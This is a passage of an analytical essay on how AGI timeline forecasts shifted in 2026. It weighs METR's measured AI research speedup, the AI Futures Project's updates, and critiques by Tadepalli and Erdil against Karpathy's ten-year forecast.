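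thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) was not surprised by the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that people inside the laboratories had been saying as much for months, and that he was more surprised by how many people had not believed them. One was the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. In a companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

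METR's finding is stronger evidence against Karpathy's forecast than any benchmark score, since his timelines were longer partly because he doubted that AI would soon speed up AI research. Even a 1.4-fold speedup would matter if AI caused most of it and it kept growing. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its view the most. At the start of the year, its members still thought progress was slower than their scenario had predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. They thought the scenario had been fairly accurate in describing 2025 agents as functioning "more like employees". That would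 have surprised Karpathy, but the scenario also described those agents as unreliable in practice.

Their forecast dates then moved earlier in steps. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead relied less on time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. Instead, they estimated how much AI was already speeding up engineers and extended that trend. Their dates moved only slightly earlier.

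Five days after METR's assessment came out on 5 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They say such a system could automate all white-collar work, so it would meet Karpathy's definition of AGI if physical jobs are excluded.

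They estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly what one gets by attributing 80 percent of METR's speedup to AI. They then projected this forward in several ways.

| Method | When it predicts a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
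| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's speedup | February 2027 |

The four methods' agreement to within 18 months is weaker support than it looks, because they rely heavily on data from one company over one year. There is also reason to doubt the last method. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speedup this large below 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of that failure but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

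If Karpathy's ten years was a median, with the same chance of arrival each year, he would have given AGI about a 14 percent chance of arriving before 2028. The lowest estimate in the AI Futures Project's range was more than twice that. In November 2026, its contributors' median dates were around the end of 2027, a little over a year away, while Karpathy's date was almost nine years away. His joke about being "5-10X pessimistic" described that gap quite well, though it had exaggerated how far he was from serious forecasters in 2025.

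### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with it. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that forecasters were reading too much into those findings.

His main objection is that METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, not whether faster research leads to AI that beats experts at everything. People with long timelines usually accept that AI may automate its own research, but they doubt the next step because AI would still need data from other kinds of work, which can't be collected just by running more experiments on a computer. Someone who in October 2026 expected progress to stall at that step had no reason to change their mind in November.

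Tadepalli also doubted that AI caused most of the speedup. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. It would make sense for a company whose researchers become more productive to give them more computers for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

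Tadepalli also questioned the employees' own estimates. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He had used a lower figure in his explainer, and calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. He doubted that the researchers would agree. He also thought people might answer differently if asked for a percentage, since few would claim to be 1,100 percent more productive.

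OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best models instead of the older GPT-5.2. It estimated that the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's staff or 30 percent of its computing power. Tadepalli calculated that switching to the best models makes a researcher about 1.3 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so it understates how much AI helps in total. Tadepalli also expected the true effect to be somewhat larger.

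Multiplying his two effects gives a speedup of nearly 1.4. That is well below METR's main estimate of 1.9, but almost equal to the estimate that includes other companies' models. His explanation could therefore account for nearly all of the speedup if the lower estimate is right, but would leave much of it unexplained if the higher one is.

Google DeepMind's progress gave Tadepalli another reason to doubt that AI's help with research decided which company led. He and many others had discounted DeepMind because they assumed that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Its new Gemini models then largely closed the public gap with those companies, even though its own figures on research automation looked less dramatic than METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research had been decisive, DeepMind should have found it much harder to catch up.

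### Erdil's two futures

Ege Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the same evidence with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in late November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. In April 2025, his median for remote work alone had been about 2045, so his forecast had become at least five years earlier but was still five years later than Karpathy's.

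They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI research without more chips or much new data, and the resulting systems improve it further, until about ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil thought there was too little evidence to expect this, and put the chance at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. In Patel's summary, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent.

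Kokotajlo answered the worry about data, which Tadepalli had also raised. He thought AI would fully automate its own research in 2027, or perhaps a year or two later. In his view, today's models need so much data only because researchers have not yet found better methods, and automated researchers would find them quickly. This is plausible, but it assumes that faster research can solve the data problem even though that problem might hold the research back, and no experiment has shown that yet.

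Erdil's two numbers are compatible because they describe two different futures. Either research soon starts to accelerate itself, or it does not and the remaining work takes a long time. If surpassing every expert and full automation come at about the same time, his forecast implies that the chance of reaching both is roughly 10 percent a year until the end of 2028, and only about 4 percent a year from then until 2040.

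Erdil's near-term forecast is also higher than a ten-year median implies. With the same chance each year, that median gives only about 14 percent before 2029. Erdil could thus say that Karpathy was too optimistic about the date of AGI and too relaxed about the next two years. Patel was struck by how much the two guests agreed on. Both thought 20 percent was enough to require a serious plan.

### What remains untested

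By late 2026, more forecasters thought ten years was too slow, because coding agents had improved so soon after the interview and researchers had then measured a speedup that Karpathy had doubted. The shift was far from universal. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave a median of 2050, though they answered before METR's assessment and the autumn's results in mathematics.

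Nearly all the new evidence comes from work that a computer can check. AI Forecast Ledger reported that Anthropic, in the video for its share sale, said its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. That job is difficult, but anyone can see whether the software runs. Employees often have to decide what needs doing, and they may not learn for months whether they chose well.

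Researchers have only begun to test agents on work like that. Wiblin's review covers simulated vending machine businesses, a group of agents that organizes live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers these odd experiments the best attempts so far to measure the gap between clean and messy tasks, and calls the nature of that gap one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

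If faster research closes the gap, the AI Futures Project could be right about 2027, and Karpathy's date would be almost eight years too late. If 2028 begins without AI that can do all white-collar work, the group's more confident contributors will need to explain why their forecasts were wrong, but Karpathy's forecast will still have more than seven years to run.
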